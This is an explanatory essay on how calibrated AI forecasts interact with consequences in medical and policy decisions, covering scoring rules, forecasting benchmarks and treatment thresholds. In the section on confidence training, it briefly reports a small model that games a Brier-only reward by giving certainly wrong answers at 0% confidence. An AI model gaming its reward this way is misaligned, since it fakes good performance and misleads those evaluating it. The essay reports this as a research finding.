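# How calibrated probabilities from AI advisors affect high-stakes human decisions

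## What a calibrated probability tells a decision-maker, and what it leaves out

An AI advisor is a system that estimates how likely an event is and leaves the decision to a person. Some are statistical risk models fitted to hospital or court records, and others are language models that forecast elections or wars. Many serious decisions depend partly on a probability, and a system that supplies a good one removes a source of error. The same decisions also depend on how good or bad each outcome would be, which these systems seldom estimate nearly as precisely. People who receive a trustworthy probability may base their decision on it and give too little thought to the consequences of acting or not acting.

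Suppose a system with a good record gives a patient a 12% chance of a dangerous blood clot in the next month. The patient's doctor must decide whether to prescribe a blood thinner, which would make a clot less likely and serious bleeding more likely. The 12% estimates how likely a clot is, but it doesn't measure how good or bad each outcome would be under each available action, such as a clot in an untreated patient or a bleed in a patient who would never have had a clot. These consequences differ between patients with the same 12% risk. The drug is more dangerous for someone with a history of bleeding ulcers, and a clot is more dangerous for someone who lives three hours from a hospital. The estimate of likelihood is also incomplete, because it doesn't include how much the drug would lower the chance of a clot.

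Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, works through a smaller decision with the same structure. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 unit, getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3, and the other two combinations involve no loss. A person therefore does best to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, and only the consequences determine it. If the walker is also carrying irreplaceable papers, so that a soaking is a loss of 9, the threshold falls to 10%. With a 12% chance of rain, it is then better to take the umbrella than to leave it at home, even though the forecast is the same.

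### Calibration and discrimination

A calibrated probability matches how often the event occurs. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give a clinical example in *Calibration*. If a model predicts a 10% risk of a condition for a group of patients, about one in ten of them should have it. They also describe a weaker standard, which requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate, and a much stronger one, which they regard as utopian because it requires the prediction to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics.

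Calibration has limited value by itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two systems each assess the same 1,000 patients, 120 of whom will have a clot.

| System | Stated probability | Patients who receive it | Clots among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| A | 12% | 250 | 30 |
| A | 32% | 250 | 80 |
| B | 12% | 1,000 | 120 |

Both systems are perfectly calibrated. System B assigns every patient the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which anyone could calculate from last year's records. If the decision threshold is 20%, doctors who follow System A treat 250 patients, including 80 of the 120 who would develop a clot without treatment, while doctors who follow System B treat nobody. If the threshold is 10%, doctors who follow System B treat all 1,000 patients, while those who follow System A treat 500, including 110 of the 120.

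What System B lacks is discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases in which the event will happen than to the cases in which it will not. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, make the point with weather that alternates between rain and sun. One forecaster announces 100% and 0% on the right days; another announces 50% every day. Over time both are calibrated. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (with 1 for rain and 0 for none), does separate them: it is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Lower is better. The score splits exactly into two parts:

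Brier score = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event happened when that probability was given. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases that received the same forecast. Both systems in the table above have a calibration score of zero, so they differ only in refinement, which is about 0.091 for System A and 0.106 for System B. Foster and Hart conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score and not calibration alone. Another of their reasons is an older mathematical result showing that a forecaster can guarantee calibration, whatever the weather does, with a procedure that ignores everything the forecaster knows about weather.

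A model can also distinguish well between higher-risk and lower-risk patients but be poorly calibrated, and this matters more when a decision depends on a threshold. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. On the usual measure of discrimination, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting, QRISK2-2011 scored 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment were offered at a predicted risk of 20%, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would qualify under QRISK2-2011 and 206 under NICE Framingham, nearly twice as many.

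Höltgen writes that calibrated predictions let a person work out how many events will occur but not which ones, which is enough only if the person cares equally about each event. To foresee how well a policy will turn out, a person needs predictions that are calibrated within each group of cases with the same stakes (how much there is to gain or lose). Suppose the drug is especially dangerous for 50 of the 250 patients whom System A puts at 12%, and 10 of those 50 have clots, compared with 20 of the other 200. The total is 30, which matches the 12% prediction. But the true frequency is 20% in the group where the choice is hardest and 10% in the rest, and no check of the 12% figure as a whole would reveal this difference.

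### Attribute substitution

None of this is a problem for a doctor who treats the 12% as one of two inputs to a decision. *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, gives a reason to think people may not do so. It proposes that many errors of judgment share one mechanism, attribute substitution, in which a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one, usually without noticing. The person means to judge one property, the target attribute, but instead judges a related property that comes to mind more readily, the heuristic attribute.

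Kahneman (2003), in the journal version of *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, counts a 1973 experiment as the most direct evidence that people asked about probability in effect report similarity. Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is orderly, rather dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each. Another group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them, after hearing that the sketch was based on tests of doubtful validity. Because the evidence was so poor, they should have ranked the fields by size, which a third group had estimated. Instead, their rankings correlated 0.98 with the resemblance rankings and −0.63 with the estimated sizes.

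Lee (2019), in *An indirect debiasing method*, describes Kahneman and Frederick's three conditions for substituting a heuristic attribute for a target attribute: the target is relatively hard to bring to mind, the heuristic is very easy to bring to mind, and deliberate reasoning fails to reject the swap. Lee tried to weaken the first condition by flashing words such as "probability" and "ratio" for a fiftieth of a second before some students chose between two trays of jelly beans, where drawing a red bean won a lottery ticket. One tray had 1 red bean in 10, and the other had 9 in 100, which meant more red beans but worse odds. Of the students shown these words, 24% chose the worse tray, against 45% of the others. In a later experiment with a different problem, the same priming had no effect on students who were holding a nine-digit number in memory. The samples were small (84 students in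 the first experiment) and the effect sizes deserve little trust, but the direction fits the theory.

A probability on a screen could plausibly meet all three conditions. The doctor has to judge whether treatment is the better course, but the screen shows no value for that. To reach one, the doctor must imagine several outcomes, compare a bleed and a clot on a common scale, and find out what the patient minds most. The likelihood is already displayed as a two-digit number, and the doctor can easily let it stand in for the full judgment because it is relevant to the choice. Kahneman reports that people are less likely to catch such errors under time pressure or when they have competing tasks, which is a concern on a busy ward, and more likely to catch them when visible cues show that a neglected factor matters. In his summary, people's behaviour depends more on "what they happen to see at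 a given moment" than on what they are able to compute.

Doctors would probably think harder with a life at stake, but Kahneman, drawing on a review of experiments with financial incentives, argues that high stakes increase effort without reliably removing errors. He attributes this partly to people using some of the extra effort to defend a choice they have already made.

Still, Kahneman and Frederick did not test this application of their theory. In their Tom W. and jelly bean cases, probability was hard to judge, so people relied on something easier, which was similarity in the first case and the number of red beans in the second. An AI advisor makes probability the easy part, and experiments are needed to show whether people then use it in place of a harder question. The theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Kahneman lists the sense that something is good or bad among the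 attributes that people register automatically. If a possible outcome is frightening, people may think first of its consequences and ignore its likelihood, an error called probability neglect.

### The substitution claim and its rivals

The substitution claim is that a crisp probability leads people to decide by likelihood and give consequences less weight than they otherwise would. Testing it requires separating perceived risk from the decision function. Perceived risk is the probability the decision-maker believes after seeing all the information, including any score. The decision function gives the chance that the person chooses a given action at each level of perceived risk. For example, D(r, high) is the share of doctors who treat when they believe the risk is r and the stakes are high, and D(r, low) is the share who treat at the same r when the stakes are low. If the claim is right,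 the gap D(r, high) − D(r, low) is smaller for doctors who have seen the number than for doctors who have not.

Other explanations would also account for a change in what doctors do, or for the lack of one.

| Explanation | Perceived risk after seeing the number | Effect of stakes, at equal perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | May stay the same | Shrinks |
| Better information | Moves toward the number | Stays the same |
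| The number is ignored | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Probability neglect | May move, with little effect on the choice | Stays large |

When a probability changes a decision, the main alternative explanation to substitution is better information. A doctor who had guessed 40%, sees 12% and stops the drug has changed course for an excellent reason. People may also ignore the number. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that risk assessments have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts algorithm aversion, in which people comply too little, with automation bias, in which they follow a tool despite available evidence that it is wrong. Automation bias is easy to confuse with substitution, but it involves a mistaken output, while substitution could occur even when the number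 is exactly right.

Three signs would support the claim. One is that decisions change although perceived risk does not. That would rule out better information as the cause, but it is weak evidence for substitution, since a doctor might also act differently because a decision backed by a number on file is easier to defend afterwards.

A reduced response to stakes is more specific evidence that people are neglecting them, provided that the comparison holds perceived risk constant. Suppose the right threshold for treatment is 5% when the stakes are high and 25% when they are low. Doctors who guess that the risk is 15% will treat only in the high-stakes case. If they instead see a calibrated probability of 2%, they will treat in neither case. The stakes no longer affect their decisions, even though the doctors have not neglected them.

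The remaining sign is that people are unaware of the change. Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), calls substitution a "silent process", but the evidence that people are completely unaware of it is not that strong. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) reports that people who made this mistake were less confident in their answer than they were on a matched problem with no tempting wrong answer. So a doctor who had made a substitution might feel some unease without being able to say why, and a questionnaire whose only question was "did you consider the consequences?" would probably not detect it.

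### The ideal experiment

The cleanest test would cross two factors. Half the doctors see the system's probability and half do not; within each half, some face a version of the case in which the stakes are high and others a version in which they are low. Chance decides who gets which. If 80% of doctors without the number treat at high stakes and 30% at low, the gap is 50 points. If the figures with the number are 60% and 45%, the gap has fallen to 15, and the fall of 35 points is the quantity of interest. (These figures are invented too.)

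The probability in the test case has to lie between the two thresholds, where the stakes should determine the decision. It should also be close to what unaided doctors already believe, so that showing it changes perceived risk as little as possible. Each doctor should see only one version. Kahneman warns that people who see every combination of factors can infer from the design that each factor matters. Here, that would make doctors think about the consequences and so remove the neglect being studied. Measuring perceived risk calls for the same caution, because question order can change the answers. In a survey Kahneman describes, students' ratings of their happiness correlated 0.66 with their number of recent dates when the question about dates came first, and hardly at all when it came second. Asking doctors for a probability before they choose could make likelihood salient even in the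 group that never saw the number, so the question has to come after the choice or go to a separate group.

A smaller gap would establish the substitution claim, but not that the doctors had decided worse. Unaided doctors might overreact to frightening outcomes, and a number that dampened their response would then improve their decisions. To tell whether the number helped or harmed, the experimenters need cases in which the better action is known at each level of stakes.

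Researchers have already run half of this design in the field, the comparison between showing and hiding the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a study in which a judge received risk scores in randomly selected cases at the first decision on pretrial release. However, the judge also received a recommendation, which depends on a threshold that someone has already chosen.

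## Measurements of AI forecasters: how good their probabilities are and how they are trained

The substitution claim is about people who receive a trustworthy probability. On many questions about world events, AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best humans. Researchers train and test these systems with scoring rules that give a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate.

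### Why honest reporting gets the best score

Under the Brier score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that a patient has a 12% chance of a clot. If she reports 12%, she has a 12% chance of a 0.88² penalty and an 88% chance of a 0.12² penalty, for an expected penalty of 0.1056. Any other report would raise that figure. The last column shows a linear penalty, which is the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring.

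| Reported probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1200 | 0.1200 |
| 5% | 0.1105 | 0.1580 |
| 12% (her true belief) | 0.1056 | 0.2112 |
| 30% | 0.1380 | 0.3480 |

If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports f, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when f equals p. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if reporting your true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the linear penalty fails this test, because a report of 0% gives the lowest expected penalty for any event the forecaster thinks less likely than not. A system trained on it would report a 0% risk for a patient with a 12% chance of a clot.

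### Training models to state their confidence

Developers train language models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the outputs that earn a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a reward that also depends on the confidence, q, that the model states with its answer:

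reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At a stated confidence of 90%, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 50%, it is 0.75 or −0.25. If an answer has a chance p of being right, stating a confidence of p gives the highest expected reward, which is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

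The reward needs its first term, for correctness, because with the Brier penalty alone a model can get a nearly perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small model did this, with a Brier score of 0.0001 and zero accuracy on questions of medium difficulty. The same model trained with the correctness term answered 63% correctly.

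Damani and colleagues tested their method on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost unchanged (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). On six sets of questions unlike those in training, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. A gap of 21 percentage points is still too wide for a doctor to rely on the stated confidence, so a hospital would have to check calibration on its own cases.

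*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning. These methods are for questions that already have answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to predicting world events, where detailed, correct examples of forecasters' reasoning are hard to get.

### ForecastBench

An AI forecaster of world events is usually a leading language model with software that guides it through a long search for evidence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. A competing system gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5–10%. Forecasters can agree and all be wrong, and nobody can check this forecast until 2040, so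 benchmarks rely on questions whose answers are known sooner.

The best-known benchmark is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. Half come from data series (will the Philippines have more riots than its recent average?) and half from prediction platforms (will fighting between India and Pakistan cause at least 100 uniformed casualties?). The AI forecasts are compared with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

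AI caught up with superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and it was the first to rank above their median forecast on the platform questions. In October, Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reported scores on the benchmark's index of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning.

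The index is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight scores 100, and answering 50% to everything scores 50. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. A score of 68.9 does not mean that 68.9% of the forecasts were right. The index is unsuitable as a training reward because on a single question it reduces to the linear score. Its designers first described it as strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected this and said the error does not affect the rankings.

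The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. For platform questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the resulting margins. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on 57 questions (0.0830 against 0.1003), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 on its own questions, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely. Data-series questions have no market price, so the institute estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it, and compares AI systems with the superforecasters through models that answered some of the same questions as each.

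The institute acknowledges that this link weakens with time and has promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is fair.

A more serious problem for anyone who wants to use these systems is that entrants could see a recent market price. Bastani and colleagues found that one leading model, GPT-4.5, mostly copied it, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. Dominus calculates that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in their instructions. The institute's baseline models scored about 68 on these questions with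 a price and 51.5 without one, barely better than answering 50% every time. Unlike specialised systems, those models could not search for news. Still, a minister or a doctor will often have a question that no market has priced, and a score of 68.8 is weaker evidence of how a system would do on such questions.

### Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting website Metaculus gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Because the questions are the same, the comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the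 newest score, −0.26, which is too close to zero to show that either team was better. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a system from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring. On August 20, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. These live contests are better evidence than earlier claims of parity based on questions whose answers were already known. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting such claims because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

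### Rare events and high stakes

A forecaster can be good on average and still forecast a particular kind of event poorly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one.

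Rare events matter most for high-stakes decisions, but real data contain few of them. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this shortage by using simulated worlds, which they can replay 1,000 times from the same starting point to measure how likely an event was. Among events in a city simulator with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%. The average forecasts of 24 language models for these events ranged from 5% to 30%, and more capable models overestimated less.

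Some of this gap would appear even with a calibrated forecaster. Suppose a forecaster can't distinguish events with a 1% chance from equally common events with a 19% chance, and gives both 10%. The forecasts are calibrated overall but look far too high if a researcher examines only the 1% events. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could. The result is therefore a reason to check a system's small probabilities before relying on them, but it is weaker evidence about the best specialised systems.

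Forecasters get no extra credit for accuracy on the events that matter most. ForecastBench has included questions on whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would keep a world record and whether India and Pakistan would fight. Reporting 30% when the true probability is 10% adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty in both cases. This equal weighting doesn't encourage a system to distort its forecasts, because honest reporting is still the best strategy whatever the stakes. But it gives developers no reason to work harder on the more important questions.

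The score also doesn't depend on whether an error would change a decision. If the true risk of a clot is 12%, forecasts of 2% and 22% add the same penalty. But only the forecast of 2% leads to the wrong choice if a doctor's decision threshold is 10%, and only the forecast of 22% does if the threshold is 20%. To train a system on the quality of decisions instead, someone would first have to specify the consequences of those decisions.

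### Forecasting the effects of an action

Most benchmarks test forecasts of what will happen, but a decision-maker needs to know what would happen under each available action. A conditional forecast, such as the probability of a recession if the Democrats win the next election, comes closer, but Alexander points out that it can still mislead. A bad economy might cause the Democrats to win and then continue, so recessions would follow their victories even if their policies did no harm. Similarly, patients on blood thinners may have more clots than other patients because doctors prescribe the drugs to those at highest risk. A causal forecast estimates the effect of the action itself.

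About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. A forecaster can approach a causal question by making a conditional forecast for every combination of relevant background facts, such as the state of the economy before the election. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI system. Alexander knows of no study of how well this method works, and it would fail if the list of facts omitted an important one.

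Real events can't directly show whether a causal forecast was right, because we never see what would have happened otherwise. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) therefore use a strategy game in *ForecastBench-Sim*, the June forerunner of the study of rare events. They copy a saved game, change one thing, such as a civilization's government, and continue playing.

In one of the November study's larger tests, Lee and colleagues revealed one fact about the future in the strategy game and asked the models to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how far to move, and on average the revisions did not improve the forecasts. No model beat a simple baseline that took frequencies from other games and ignored the new fact.

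The models did better in a simulated epidemic, where the researchers asked how many people would become infected if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. All 23 models in that comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. However, the researchers told the models how well the vaccine worked. A doctor or minister seldom knows how well an action will work, and estimating this is often the hardest part of the forecast. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations.

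### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI", which estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals in the world. Under the long-term plan, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) summarises it, the system would weigh many candidate theories of the world by how well the evidence supports them and combine their predictions. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if that probability crossed a specified threshold.

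People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later theoretical paper on the proposal, applies the threshold to how much giving a prediction raises the log-odds of harm, compared with withholding it. The odds are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is as large as a rise from 10% to about 18%. Whether one threshold should cover both depends on how bad the harm is. The paper also acknowledges that the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding a prediction is risky. In a hospital, for example, a patient could die of the disease if the AI refused to advise a treatment.

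### The value of doing the forecasting

Harford argues that a decision-maker who only receives a number, even an accurate one, misses the benefits of working it out, just as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting and redrafting. He says a good scenario-planning exercise is valuable partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to consider possible futures in a structured way. He also cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

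This may explain substitution. People who work through several futures may think about what living in each would be like, and reading a number on a screen doesn't require that. But Harford cites no experiment comparing the decisions of people who made a forecast with those of people who received one. Forecasting practice could also make people think less about what each future would be like, since tournaments reward them for concentrating on likelihood.

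De Neufville agrees that decision-makers struggle to use the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome is likely and what would change its probability. But he is more hopeful about AI because it can answer their follow-up questions in detail, whereas convening human forecasters to examine every alternative is often too slow and expensive. FutureSearch's 7% came with an explanation of the obstacles and suggestions for further questions. A decision-maker who pursued those questions would recover some of the thinking that Harford fears losing, though one in a hurry could still read only the number.

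## When a probability is enough to decide: the theory

A person with a reliable probability can decide once they know which side of the decision threshold it falls on. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) traces the formula for this threshold to a 1975 article on medical decisions by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Besides the probability, the formula uses two quantities, B and H. In the blood clot example, B is how much treatment helps a patient who would otherwise have a clot, and H is how much it harms a patient who would never have had one.

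If the probability of a clot is p, treatment has an expected gain of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger than the cost when

p > H / (H + B)

Two patients each have a 12% chance of a clot. The drug would help them equally if a clot were coming, but one has a history of bleeding ulcers, so needless treatment would harm that patient three times as much.

| Patient | B | H | Threshold | Expected result of treating at 12% | Better choice |
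|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history of ulcers | 9 | 1 | 10% | 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 1 = +0.20 | Treat |
| History of ulcers | 9 | 3 | 25% | 0.12 × 9 − 0.88 × 3 = −1.56 | Do not treat |

Only the ratio of B to H affects the threshold, so the doctor doesn't have to measure either on an absolute scale. The formula can also be used to work out the ratio from a doctor's threshold, even if the doctor has never thought about it. A doctor who treats everyone above 10% acts as if B were nine times H, while a threshold of 50% implies that the two are equal.

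If a test is available, there are two thresholds for the probability of disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives them from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the test is worth doing. Above the upper threshold, the doctor should treat without testing.

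### The risk of an event and the benefit of acting

The original formula was for a patient who may already have a disease. A forecast of a future clot is a slightly different case, because the drug changes the probability that the clot will happen. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn that a doctor who puts the risk of a future event into the original formula can count the event twice, once in the probability and again in the value of the outcomes. For these cases they derive another threshold:

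threshold = (harm of treatment × weight on that harm) / relative risk reduction

The relative risk reduction is the share of events that treatment prevents. Suppose a drug prevents 75% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 3 of every 100 patients. For patients who mind a bleed and a clot equally, the weight is 1 and the threshold is 4%. Among 100 such patients with a 12% risk of a clot, the drug would prevent nine clots and cause three bleeds. If these patients mind a bleed four times as much as a clot, the threshold rises to 16% and they should decline the drug. The original formula gives the same answers if B is the net gain to someone who would have had a clot, after allowing for the clots the drug fails to prevent and the bleeds it causes.

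Djulbegovic and colleagues assume that the relative risk reduction is the same at every level of risk, which they consider true of most medical treatments. Under that assumption, the patients at highest risk gain most from treatment, and a doctor can safely use risk to decide whom to treat first. Without it, patients at lower risk can gain more. For example, a treatment might cut one patient's risk from 40% to 39% and another's from 10% to 4%. It would then prevent one event for every 100 patients like the first and six for every 100 like the second. If it also did equally serious harm to 3 in every 100 patients, only the patient with the 10% risk should have it. Even if a system reported both patients' risks correctly, a doctor who used them to decide whom to treat first would choose the wrong patient.

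Estimating a treatment's benefit requires evidence of its effect, usually from a trial that compares treated and untreated groups. AI systems have so far been worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones, so a system may estimate a risk precisely but give a much rougher estimate of how much acting would reduce it.

### One threshold for everyone

Many guidelines set a single threshold for all patients. For healthy women at risk of breast cancer, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, recommends annual surveillance if the predicted five-year risk is below 1.7%, and some form of preventive treatment if it is higher. Under the original formula, this threshold is right for a woman whose benefit from treatment if she would otherwise develop cancer is about 58 times her loss from treatment if she would not. Dominitz and Manski found no reasoning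 for the figure in the guideline's documentation. They think it curious that the threshold doesn't vary with age or other illnesses, even though these may change how much harm a wrong decision does. By contrast, American recommendations on screening for colorectal cancer do vary with age, and imply that people over 85 should not be screened at any level of risk.

Whoever sets a single threshold makes a judgment about consequences for every patient at once, even though the threshold can look like a technical setting. Machine-learning researchers often use 50%, which Dominitz and Manski describe as a convention. That threshold makes sense if the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, which is rarely true in medicine.

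Dominitz and Manski measure a decision by its regret, which is the welfare a patient loses compared with the best decision for the true probability. They use a simple case, such as surgery to remove a tumour that may be malignant. Welfare is 1 for a healthy patient who has no surgery and 0 for a patient whose cancer goes untreated. Surgery always removes the cancer, so every patient who has surgery has the same welfare, U, whether or not the tumour was malignant. The threshold, the probability of cancer above which surgery is the better choice, is then 1 − U. If the estimated and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold, regret is zero, however far apart they are. If they are on opposite sides, regret is the difference between the true probability and the threshold.

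One of their results is that perfect probabilities with a single threshold can be worse than no probabilities at all. Suppose that half the patients are robust, with U = 0.9, and half are frail, with U = 0.1. The right thresholds are 10% and 90%, but the hospital uses 50% for everyone. A robust patient with a 50% chance of cancer then goes without surgery and has an expected welfare of 0.5 instead of 0.9. A frail patient with a chance just above 50% has surgery and an expected welfare of 0.1 instead of nearly 0.5. In the worst case, the average regret is 0.4. If a surgeon with no probabilities operated on every robust patient and no frail ones, the regret would never exceed 0.1.

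Dominitz and Manski also computed the worst case for four equally common groups, with U at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9.

| What the decision-maker has | Maximum regret |
|---|---|
| Perfect probabilities and the best single threshold | 0.28 |
| No probabilities, but knowledge of each group's U | 0.20 |
| Estimates from ten patients per group, with each group's own threshold | 0.04 |
| Perfect probabilities, with each group's own threshold | 0 |

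Rough probabilities with the right thresholds did far better than perfect probabilities with a shared threshold. But these are worst cases, and the groups differ a great deal. A shared threshold would do much less damage if most patients' risks were far from any threshold, or if the right thresholds were close together.

In the same model, a precise probability can't make up for a vague estimate of how good or bad the consequences are. Surgery is the better choice when p + U is greater than 1, so an error of 0.05 in U matters as much as an error of 0.05 in p. If p is known to be 0.12 but a patient can only say that U is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, the sum lies between 0.97 and 1.07, and either choice could be better.

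### Net benefit

Medical researchers can include consequences when they compare risk models, through a measure called net benefit. At a chosen threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

True positives are the patients above the threshold who would have the event, false positives are those above it who would not, and n is the number of patients. The fraction t / (1 − t) equals H / B, so it converts needless treatments into the same units as useful ones. Decision curve analysis plots the result over a range of thresholds.

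In the first section's hypothetical comparison, System A sorted 1,000 patients by risk and System B gave them all 12%. At a threshold of 10%, doctors using System A treat 110 patients who would have had a clot and 390 who would not. The net benefit is 110 − 390/9, or about 67 per 1,000 patients, which is as good as treating 67 people who needed the drug and nobody else. Doctors using System B treat everyone, for a net benefit of about 22. At a threshold of 20%, the net benefit is 37.5 for System A and zero for System B, because doctors using System B then treat nobody.

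*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) generalizes the comparison by valuing a predictor by the expected payoff to someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability. Net benefit is therefore a better guide to usefulness than the Brier score, but researchers still have to decide which thresholds are reasonable. Each point on a decision curve also applies one threshold to everybody, so it doesn't account for the differences between patients that made the shared threshold perform so poorly.

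### When the forecaster does not know the payoffs

The developer of an AI advisor usually doesn't know who will use its probabilities or what they have at stake, which makes calibration valuable. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) starts from the classical result that if forecasts are fully calibrated, no rule based on the forecast alone does better on average than taking the action that would be best if the forecast were correct. Among patients whose forecast is 12%, 12% have clots, so the action with the best expected result at 12% also has the best average result for that group. This holds for any payoffs that are the same for every patient. A doctor who also knows about a patient's ulcers may be able to do better.

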